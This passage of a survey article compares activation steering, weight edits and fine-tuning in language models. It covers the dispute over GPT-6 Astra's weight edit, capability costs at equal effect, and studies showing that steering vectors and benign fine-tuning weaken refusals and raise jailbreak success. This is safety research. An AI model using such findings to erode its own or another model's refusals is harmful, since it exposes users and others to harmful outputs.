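| Steering vector from average differences | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Steering vector trained with SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| LoRA trained with SPLIT | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Single-matrix fine-tuning with SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.43 |

The method used to find the vector mattered much more than whether the change took the form of a vector or a LoRA. However, the tests covered concepts and styles, and left safety-critical behavior and long conversations largely unexplored.

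Weight edits that cover the whole model may differ more from activation steering. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tuned one copy of a model toward a behavior and another toward its opposite, then used the difference between their weights as a direction. Adding that direction to the model's weights could change traits such as sycophancy, and the change often carried over to new situations better than the effects of activation steering did. Two methods can therefore have the same effect on the examples a developer used but different effects on others.

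### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's edit

A public argument began in November 2026 over whether a weight edit is really steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks, and predicted that such models would take over much of what training algorithms do.

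Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the announcement conflated different experiments. Astra identified the functions of some tiny networks by reading their raw weights, but it improved Qwen by writing Python programs that ran the model and analyzed its activations.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the procedure from Astra's logs, and the first steps are familiar. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles. The average difference in activations gave a looping direction u. It then edited feed-forward output matrices in layers 15 and 19:

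W → W − α uuᵀW

With α = 1, this is the folded removal described above, and Steer2Edit uses an update of the same general form. Removing the direction in these two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it only to 12.5%. Astra then found that a larger α worked better. Its final edit applied α = 6 to only the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote most strongly along u in looping text, and accuracy reached 55%. With α = 6, a neuron that used to write 1 along u writes 1 − 6 = −5, which pushes the model away from looping.

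Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, concluded that the result was activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. The algebra supports them. At each token, the edit adds

(v·z)u

to the residual stream, where z lists the activations of the neurons and v has an entry of −6 × (what the neuron writes along u) for each edited neuron. Imagine that only two neurons are edited, and that they write 0.5 and 0.2 along u, so v = (−3, −1.2). In looping text, where their activations might be 2 and 1, the edit adds −7.2 along u. In productive text, where they might be 0.1 and 0, it adds only −0.3. The weights are the same in both cases, but the edit does much more when the model is looping.

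A permanent weight edit can thus be conditional without a separate monitor. In the real model, though, the condition is rather weak. Syed found that the edited neurons wrote 40% to 56% more along u in looping text than in text where the model finished its reasoning, so the edit still acts on successful reasoning at about two thirds of its strength on loops.

Astra's condition for when to push can be improved. Wang and colleagues got a better result by keeping Astra's direction u and training v, the vector that determines when to push. Barry chose v by solving an optimization problem. The edit had to push looping tokens away from u by at least a fixed amount, barely move productive tokens and change as few weights as possible. No v met every requirement, so Barry penalized violations instead of forbidding them. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and did about as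 well, scoring 51.7% on MATH-500 compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same tests.

Syed's results add that an input-dependent edit and a constant one can do different jobs. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, and a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit scored 46.7%. Together they scored 62.2%. Astra's edit tended to produce long reasoning that was usually right if it ended, and adding Syed's made it end more often. Both are weight edits, and the useful difference between them is whether the push depends on the input. (Part of the gain just undoes a handicap. With its thinking mode switched off, the unedited model scored 41.0%.)

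Astra did change the weights, and the edited model that Takehi posted on Hugging Face, *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*, loads with standard software. But the critics are right that the Qwen experiment is poor evidence for a new kind of optimization, since a researcher who knew the steering literature could have built the same edit. Their analysis doesn't apply to the separate finding that Astra could read very small networks.

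### Where the equivalence ends

A gate with a threshold can't be folded into a matrix, even with a bias term. Suppose the second number of an activation measures how simple a question is, and the gate adds 3 to brevity whenever that number exceeds 5. The gate adds 0 when the number is 4 and 3 when it is 8. A matrix with a bias that matched both results would add 1.5 at 6, halfway between them, but the gate adds 3. Conditional activation steering is even harder to fold in, because its single check governs the whole answer.

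The weights can still approximate a gate. Neurons respond nonlinearly to the residual stream, so some of them already stay nearly inactive until a certain kind of text appears. Astra's edit relied on neurons like these for its condition. If the model has no suitable neuron, the developer has to train or add one. Activation capping would need only one extra neuron per capped layer, though of a kind that most current models don't use. In each case the developer also loses the explicit threshold, which is easy to adjust when there are too many false alarms.

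The methods differ in practice even when their outputs are exactly equal. Steering code can record when it intervened and how strongly at each token. An edited matrix applies the same change as part of an ordinary multiplication, so logging it separately requires knowing which direction to measure. A downloaded model also includes any edit folded into its weights, but not the steering code.

Reversing a folded edit may require information that the new weights no longer contain. In the two-number example, the removal replaced the row (2, 1) with (0, 0), and knowing d doesn't help recover the old numbers, so the developer needs a saved copy. Astra's edit looks more drastic but is easier to reverse. It multiplied each edited neuron's output along u by −5, so anyone who knows u and the list of neurons can divide by −5 to recover the original weights, apart from rounding errors.

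## What each method costs in capability

Weight edits, steering vectors and conditional interventions can all make a model less fluent, less knowledgeable, worse at reasoning or worse at following instructions. The damage usually grows with the strength of the change, so a weak steering vector may look less damaging than a strong weight edit just because it is weaker. To compare the methods fairly, a researcher has to adjust them until they have the same effect on the target behavior before measuring the loss in other capabilities.

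### Comparing methods at equal effect

Suppose a developer tries two ways of making answers shorter, each at two strengths, and gets these invented results:

| Method | Strength | Answers shortened by | Accuracy lost in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 20% | 1 point |
| A | High | 40% | 6 points |
| B | Low | 40% | 3 points |
| B | High | 60% | 12 points |

For the same 40% cut in the behavior, B loses half as much capability as A, but A looks far gentler if the developer compares only A at low strength with B at high strength. The developer can get a trade-off curve for each method by measuring it at many strengths and plotting capability loss against effect. The curves show which method loses less capability for a given effect, how large an effect each can reach, and whether the damage builds up gradually or appears suddenly. One setting dominates another if it has a larger effect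 and a smaller capability loss. When two curves cross, the better method depends on how large an effect the developer needs.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, define the cost at equal effect as

cost = capability(0) − capability(α*)

where α* is the steering strength that moves the behavior a fixed fraction, usually half, of the way to its extreme. They used this measure to find out whether steering costs more in compressed models, which store each weight in fewer bits. In three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering sentiment cost 2 to 5 points of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any compression. Compression to 8 bits left that cost almost unchanged, and the results at 4 bits were inconclusive.

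The measure broke down when the researchers steered the length of the models' reasoning. Steering toward shorter reasoning cut it by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the answers suddenly became empty. Steering toward longer reasoning worked gradually until the model could no longer finish an answer. The researchers recorded a length of zero whenever every answer failed, so in three of the four models total collapse counted as the largest effect, and α* lay partway to that collapse. They fixed the measure by ignoring any strength at which more than 10% of answers failed. Steering did shorten a movie plot smoothly, but with a different model and a different kind of task, so a developer can't assume that steering for brevity will always be gradual.

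### SteerScope and the lead of prompting

The broadest set of trade-off curves comes from SteerScope, the benchmark Yang and colleagues used in their October 2026 comparison of 23 methods. The methods fall into four families: those that compute a steering direction without training, those that train one, those that use a separate network to generate the intervention, and baselines (two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning). The researchers tested them on up to 500 target concepts in each of the two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, with the concept present in only one answer of each pair.

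One of the 15 metrics is how strongly the concept appears in the model's answers, which GPT-4o mini scored from 0 to 2. Eleven others measure side effects on fluency, relevance to the user's request, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, compliance with precise instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters.

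To draw a single curve for each method, Yang and colleagues combined the eleven side effects:

composite = (1/11) × Σ (loss on metric j / range of metric j)

A drop of 0.2 in fluency on its two-point scale counts as 0.10, and a drop of 5 percentage points in MMLU accuracy counts as 0.05. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.15/11, or about 0.014. Improvements count as negative losses. Because the composite is an average, it can be small even when one capability drops severely. For example, a model that lost 66 percentage points in mathematics and nothing else would score only 0.06.

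The earlier finding that no steering method beat a prompt without doing more harm used this composite to measure harm, and it held at both model sizes. A language model had written the prompt for each concept. A-PSR, a trained vector with a gate that sets its strength token by token, did have a stronger effect than the prompt. In the larger model it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, with a composite harm of 0.12. A developer who needs a very strong effect might accept that much harm.

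The result depends little on weighting all eleven metrics equally. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method dominated the prompt in either model. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two capabilities therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a method that beats the prompt.

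SteerScope provides less evidence about weight editing than about steering. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the steering methods but tested LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one setting each, so each appears as a point instead of a curve. They also fine-tuned the models on only 20 concepts to save computation.

The cross-language test directly compares the main types of method. The researchers trained each method in English, then gave the models requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The results below are for the 9-billion-parameter model and show changes on two-point scales. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages.

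| Method | Concepts tested | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50 | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| LoRA | 50 | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 15 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| A-PSR (trained, gated vector) | 50 | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Mean-difference vector | 50 | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |

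The prompt outperforms LoRA, fine-tuning and the mean-difference vector on these measures. A-PSR produced a larger gain than the prompt but lost five times as much relevance in English. LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same effect in English, but fine-tuning lost nearly three times as much relevance. The two were tested on different numbers of concepts, so this gap may partly reflect which concepts were used. LoRA's loss of relevance nearly tripled outside English while its effect on the concept held up, so testing only in English would have greatly understated the loss.

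### How much steering fits within a budget

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) starts from the amount of capability loss a developer will accept and looks for the largest change in behavior within that limit. Raj calls the result a behavior-capability frontier. Raj tested contrastive activation addition on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility.

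For each behavior, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect, without looking at capability. Raj then measured accuracy at several strengths on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The rule for an acceptable strength was

C(α) ≥ −ε

where ε is the budget. To get C(α), Raj estimated the change in accuracy on each test, took the lower end of its confidence interval, and kept the worst of the three. If the worst test has an estimated loss of 1.2 points but the true loss could plausibly be 2.6, the strength fits a 3-point budget and not a 1-point one. Raj picked the acceptable strength with the largest effect, froze it, and tested it on new questions.

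There were 56 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction:

| Budget | Combinations with an acceptable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

On average across the selected interventions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer almost as much on new questions (12.4 points) as on the selection data (12.5 points). Most failures at the tightest budget came from the capability tests.

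Some of those failures may be statistical noise. If steering corrects the model's answers on 4% of 1,500 questions and makes them wrong on another 4%, accuracy stays the same. But the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy is still more than a point below zero, so a harmless intervention would fail the 1-point budget.

Raj also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would change the behavior. One control used random vectors of the same length, and another used vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled. A third used random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. All three had average effects close to zero, so the change in behavior came from the vector's direction and not from the disturbance itself.

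The budget protected only the abilities that Raj had included in it. Steering chosen under the 3-point limit reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the limit, and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. With only 64 GSM8K questions per condition, the accuracy loss was statistically clear in 14 of 56 conditions. *How Far Can You Steer?* doesn't include prompting or weight editing, so its results don't show how steering compares with them.

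### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

All three of Raj's protected tests are multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires the model to write out its working. A model can answer a multiple-choice question in one pass, by giving the highest probability to the right letter. A developer who steers only the newest token therefore adds the vector once for a multiple-choice answer but about 300 times for a written answer of 300 tokens, where each token also builds on any mistakes in the earlier ones.

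When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried, but it fell from 80% to 36% when they steered every token of the question. They therefore switched to GSM8K as their main test. Similarly, Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores did not reveal broken writing in backdoored models.

MMLU can detect the damage if the model has to reason in writing before it answers. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, used it this way to test Auto Steer, Goodfire's commercial tool that picks sparse autoencoder features to match a plain-language request. They asked Llama models to answer 171 questions in 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or empathetic. When a prompt set the style, accuracy was 66.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 86.9% in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 46.3% and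 73.4% when Auto Steer set it. Part of the loss came from answers that never stated a choice, which the researchers counted as wrong.

Steered models may also fail to stop generating text. Under Raj's 3-point budget, Llama 3.1 8B was still generating after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered toward making things up. Raj excluded those prompts, so the behavior scores omit the worst failures.

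The intended effect can disappear in written answers too. Steering still raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but it slightly increased the tendency to make things up, whether it was meant to raise or lower it. Two methods with equal effects on multiple-choice questions may therefore differ in their effects on written answers, so a matched comparison has to measure the behavior there.

Perplexity, the other common check, can be a poor measure of fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, LoRA and three steering methods in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. It found no correlation between the perplexity of a model's answers and a judge model's fluency ratings. Repetition is highly predictable, so a steered model that kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" could get a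 good perplexity score. Fine-tuned models sometimes got bad scores for fluent but unusual sentences. The share of distinct words in an answer, a much simpler measure, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

Eshraghi and colleagues judged damage by the perplexity of the model's answers, which repetition can improve, so there is reason for caution about the earlier results on choosing which tokens to steer. The studies of DSAS and GAPS measured perplexity on fixed Wikipedia sentences, which avoids this problem but doesn't test the model's own writing.

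### Why the studies disagree

The ranking of methods depends on the target behavior. Macocco and colleagues found that prompting and LoRA were better than steering at making a model talk about a given concept, such as carrots, and produced more fluent text. For reducing toxicity, all three steering methods worked better than prompting or LoRA. This may be because a prompt designed to provoke toxicity can weaken the effect of an instruction not to be toxic, while a steering vector is applied regardless of the prompt.

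*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar split. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. On imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and the prompted model scored 89.1. A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it seems much less able to supply the many facts needed to imitate a particular person.

The same method can do well in one study and fail in another. AUSteer came fairly close to Steer2Edit at making Llama 2 7B refuse attacks, but in SteerScope, AUSteer had almost no effect on the target concepts. SteerScope's ranking is therefore weak evidence about how well methods produce refusal.

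The loss of capability also varies with the target style. In the smaller Llama model, Auto Steer left accuracy at 60.8% when the target was a concise style but reduced it to 24.7% when the target was an educational one. Sprejer and colleagues point out that academic questions already call for formal, analytical answers, so steering toward those styles changes little. An average over 14 styles therefore depends heavily on which styles the researchers chose.

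The loss in capability also depends on the model. With Auto Steer, the 8-billion-parameter model lost about 20 points and the 70-billion-parameter one about 13. But size doesn't reliably prevent large losses, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost nearly half of its accuracy in school mathematics after a Steer2Edit refusal edit. Macocco and colleagues found a larger difference between base models, which only continue text, and the instruction-tuned versions that companies deploy as chatbots. Steering toward a concept barely worked in the instruction-tuned versions, and their text stayed fluent largely because the steering had changed so little. Without a matched comparison, that fluency could be mistaken for evidence that steering does little damage.

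Results also conflict because of differences in the amount of training data. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that LoRA steered Llama 3.1 8B toward truthful answers less well than the paper's own steering method and did more damage elsewhere. Both methods learned from small sets of examples, and SteerScope's results suggest that this could explain LoRA's weaker performance. With 24 labeled examples per concept in Gemma 2 9B, LoRA improved a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 0.09, while a mean-difference vector improved it by 0.21. With all 144 examples, LoRA improved the score by 0.69 and the vector by 0.35. The test prompts and sampling differed between the two comparisons, so only the reversal in rank is informative. In the 2-billion-parameter model, LoRA led with either amount of data.

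A weak baseline can also determine a study's result. Xu and colleagues tested how well different vectors could make Gemma 2 9B choose the answers typical of a psychopathic personality. The unsteered model did so 50% of the time, a mean-difference vector raised this to 53%, and a trained vector to 99%. A study that uses only mean-difference vectors may therefore show that this way of finding vectors works poorly without showing that steering does. The unsteered model is also part of the baseline. In Bhandari and Wade's study, compressing one model, Mistral 7B, to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K score by 18 points before any steering, several times the drop from steering its sentiment at full precision.

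Finally, many studies compare capability loss without matching how strongly each method changes behavior. In the smaller model, Auto Steer scored 3.34 out of 5 for behavior and prompting scored 2.98, so Auto Steer's larger effect may explain some of its extra loss of accuracy. But combining prompting with steering scored 3.86 for behavior and 52.9% for accuracy, better than steering alone on both. Auto Steer alone was therefore a poor choice in that model, however strong an effect the developer wanted. In the larger model, the combination had a weaker effect than Auto Steer alone but preserved more accuracy.

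### What a condition can save

If a gate makes one decision per request, the average loss on harmless requests is

average loss = f × L

where f is the share of harmless requests that set it off and L is the loss when it fires. An intervention that costs 10 points of accuracy would cost only 0.1 points on average with a 1% false alarm rate. The average can mislead, though. If the gate fires on 30% of chemistry questions, chemistry students lose 3 points while most other users lose nothing.

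A badly placed threshold can cancel the capability benefit of conditional intervention. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.3 70B. One of them, StTP, steers tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text. In this model, neutral tokens also fell on the wrong side, so StTP steered ordinary text and lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. Another method, StMP, kept the score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's. Activation capping preserved capability better still, at least on the benchmarks Lu and colleagues used to tune it.

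SteerScope can't measure how much capability a monitor preserves by leaving some requests alone. A-PSR's gate varies the strength of the intervention from token to token, but the researchers wanted the target concept in every answer, so every request called for intervention.

### What a decisive comparison would need

A decisive study would apply a prompt, a weight edit, an always-on steering vector and a conditional intervention to the same models, including at least one much larger than 9 billion parameters. The targets would include adding a style, shortening answers and suppressing harmful behavior, because the ranking of the methods changes with the target. Each method would get the same examples and tuning effort, and would be tested at enough strengths to draw a curve. The researchers would then choose the settings that produce equal effects in written answers to new prompts, and use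 them to measure performance in mathematics, coding, factual accuracy and long conversations. They would count empty and endless answers as failures.

The monitored intervention also needs to be tested on a realistic mix of requests, in which harmful ones are rare. Researchers would have to report losses on borderline subjects separately, because many easy requests could hide them.

No study appears to have met all these conditions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) still lists more systematic evaluation of steering, and of how it interacts with other ways of adapting models, as future work. SteerScope comes closest on side effects, but it includes neither a monitor that leaves most requests alone nor curves for weight editing. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares four methods on 11 tasks: fixed steering, steering whose strength depends on the context,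 LoRA, and a related method that trains changes to activations. Its performance score measures success at the target task, on 50 test prompts each, but not the loss of other abilities. Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with steering at equal accuracy on ordinary tasks but left out prompting and monitors.

One gap, the lack of a trade-off curve for weight editing on all eleven side effects, would be fairly easy to fill. Xu and colleagues have already drawn curves for LoRA by multiplying its trained weight change by different strengths, and SteerScope's existing LoRA adapters could be run the same way without new training.

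## Unintended changes to refusal and other behavior

If a developer steers a model toward shorter answers and its MMLU score doesn't change, the model can still answer exam questions. But the score doesn't show whether the model now flatters users more or agrees to requests it used to refuse.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured both kinds of change in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five steering methods to remove refusals, reduce bias or reduce false statements, and tested the models on 18 datasets. For everything except the target behavior, they computed

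entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

which counts changes in either direction. On reasoning tests, average entanglement stayed below 2% whatever they steered. It was highest for social behaviors such as sycophancy and for moral and political judgments, where it exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some changes had no obvious connection with the target. Steering against false statements shifted the models' political views by up to 28% to the left in some cases and 25% to the right in others.

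### Which behaviors move together

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped these effects in much more detail. They listed 67 behaviors, from empathy to caution with numbers, and built a steering vector for each from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. Depending on the model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they were built for. They tested each of these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts that gave the behaviors a chance to appear. For example, "Book me a flight" gives a model a reason to ask for details.

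A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always from 1 to 4. The side effect of behavior A on behavior B is the slope of B's score against the strength of A's vector, averaged over the prompts. Measuring these effects took about 128,000 answers from each of the three models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically clear side effect, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change between the lowest and highest steering strengths was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

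Most of the variation followed a single pattern: models became either more elaborate or more terse. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward minimal answers lowered the scores for giving examples and for initiative by 0.92 and 0.90 points. A short answer has less room for either, but differences in length explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. A model steered toward brevity will therefore probably volunteer less, which could be a problem when a user asks about medication and doesn't think to ask about interactions.

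Side effects between two behaviors often depend on which one the developer steers. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the behavior pairs with clear effects in both directions.

These scores depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model largely agreed with the first, but a human rater's ranking of the answers met the researchers' standard of agreement for only 4 of 15 important behaviors.

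### Predicting side effects before steering

Similarity between steering vectors was a weak predictor of side effects in Ong and colleagues' tests, where even the best version of this measure explained only 23% of the variation. Using it assumes that similar vectors have similar effects. But the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict cases where steering one behavior increases a second, while steering the second decreases the first.

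Their own method represents the steered behavior and the affected behavior differently. The steered behavior has its steering vector v, and the affected behavior has a probe r that recognizes it in a later layer. A matrix P, fitted to ordinary unsteered text, estimates how a change at the steered layer will look by the time it reaches the probe:

predicted side effect = r · (Pv)

This can give opposite signs. Suppose each activation vector has two components and P leaves it unchanged. Let thoroughness have v = (1, 0) and r = (1, −1), and let disclosing uncertainty have v = (0, 1) and r = (1, 1). Steering toward thoroughness then changes disclosure by (1, 1)·(1, 0) = 1, while steering toward disclosure changes thoroughness by (1, −1)·(0, 1) = −1.

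The method needs only 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The plain cosine scored 66% to 75% on the same kind of test, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. The method's advantage is clearer in ranking all of a vector's side effects, where it beat the plain cosine in all three models.

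The forecast is also better at predicting the direction of a side effect than its size. The tenth of side effects it predicted would be largest contained only about a fifth of those that turned out to be largest. A developer could find more of them by checking the behaviors that other steering vectors usually disturb. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but it would miss too many large side effects to replace testing.

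Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. This matters particularly for safety because some developers check that similarity for new vectors and treat a low value as reassuring. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found that vectors made for harmless purposes, such as getting answers in a fixed data format, can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

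### An audit of preventative steering

Preventative steering, which adds the vector for a bad trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, seemed attractive largely because it preserved MMLU scores. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues examined whether it also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three models on either sycophantic or made-up answers, at steering strengths from 0 to 3, and tested the resulting models on three safety benchmarks. One of these, HarmBench, measures attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out.

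| Model | Training data | Attack success at strength 0 | Attack success at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Made-up answers | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Made-up answers | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Made-up answers | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic answers | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophantic answers | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Sycophantic answers | 48% | 48% |

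With the made-up answers, steering cut attack success by 39 to 85 points. Making things up, the trait steering was meant to prevent, fell much less, to between 70% and 95% at strength 3. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96% on that trait.

These changes barely showed up in MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues report that, for any one model and trait, the score changed by at most 2.1 points as they varied the steering strength. Llama's 4.9-point spread, mentioned earlier, is probably wider because it combines the two traits, and so reflects differences in training data as well as steering.

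The training data also explains much of the apparent safety gain. Without preventative steering, the Llama trained on made-up answers carried out 61% of the harmful requests, while the one trained on sycophantic answers carried out 8%. Training on made-up answers seems to have weakened the model's refusals, and steering counteracted some of that effect. The audit didn't measure how often the original models carried out harmful requests, so it can't show whether steering fully restored refusals.

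With the sycophantic answers, the benchmarks gave conflicting results. In Qwen 2.5 14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Someone who ran only one benchmark could have concluded that steering made the model safer, less safe or neither. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing safety after fine-tuning, also warns against relying on a single safety benchmark. Each result in the audit comes from one training run, so small changes, such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9%, may be noise.

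The audit can't establish whether preventative steering has worse side effects than steering at run time. Tang and colleagues applied run-time steering to the original models, which showed the traits 4% to 34% of the time, rather than to the fine-tuned models, which showed them 89% to 100% of the time. No run-time strength brought the original models into the fine-tuned models' range, so the researchers couldn't compare the methods at equal effect. They also measured refusals only for preventative steering. Applying the run-time vector to the fine-tuned models and running the same safety tests would have been a fairer comparison.

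### Specificity without robustness

Many developers want fewer refusals of harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The model should still refuse a request for a real weapon. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the question of whether steering changes only its target into three parts:

- **General specificity** means that the model keeps its fluency, knowledge and mathematics.
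- **Control specificity** means that it keeps the behavior closest to the target, in this case refusing plainly harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity** means that it keeps that related behavior under unusual or adversarial conditions, such as a jailbreak.

Five steering methods were tested on four models. The methods were designed to keep the models refusing harmful requests, in most cases by including such refusals in the training examples. The table gives the score without steering, followed by the range of changes, in percentage points, across the five methods.

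| Model | Answers harmless requests that look harmful | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 97% (−10 to +1) | 55% (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 88% (−3 to +5) | 60% (−18 to −5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% (+16 to +32) | 95% (−8 to +1) | 92% (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% (+9 to +18) | 92% (+4) | 60% (−16 to −10) |

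All five methods made every model more helpful and less resistant to jailbreaks, while safety on plain harmful requests mostly held up. The usual tests would have approved most of these vectors, since scores on MMLU and school mathematics also changed little, apart from one method that cost Qwen 29 points on MMLU. (Goyal and Daumé describe Llama 3.1 8B's loss of robustness as 35% to 55%, which is relative to its starting score of 55%.)

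They suggest that a disguised harmful request produces activations close to those of a harmless one. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also make it more likely to answer the disguised one. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations from one layer of Qwen, which is suggestive at best.

Steering can have unintended effects beyond refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory when the two conflicted. The models did so and still answered well without a document, but they became more vulnerable to irrelevant or misleading text.

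### Ordinary fine-tuning also erodes refusals

Steering is not unusual in having these effects. Fine-tuning on data with nothing harmful in it can do more damage to refusals than most of the vectors above. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two models on everyday instructions and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmful compliance | Qwen 2.5 7B: MMLU |
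|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

After full fine-tuning, a developer would have noticed from Llama's MMLU score that something was wrong. The problem is harder to notice with the LoRA trained on 5,000 examples, because Llama lost only about 3 points on MMLU but complied with seven times as many harmful requests. The same training barely affected Qwen's refusals, so a developer can't assume that a recipe that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

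Extra safety training before fine-tuning didn't reliably preserve refusals. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on another 256 examples of refusals, after which it complied with none of the harmful requests. Full fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples then raised compliance to 85.7%, higher than without the extra safety training.

The fine-tuned model still seems to recognize harmful requests. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activation at the start of the answer from the safety-trained model into its fine-tuned version, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing over complying. Fine-tuning had mainly changed what the model did with the information. This may be why tests of knowledge are so uninformative about refusal.

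The subject of the training data doesn't determine how fine-tuning affects a model's safety. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than training on harmful data did. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical had become safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe.

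These results don't show that steering is safer than fine-tuning, because the studies used different targets and tests. They also provide little evidence about edits computed by formula, such as Steer2Edit. Where an edit is equivalent to a steering vector, it should have the same side effects, so switching from one to the other should not improve safety.

### Does a gate confine the side effects?

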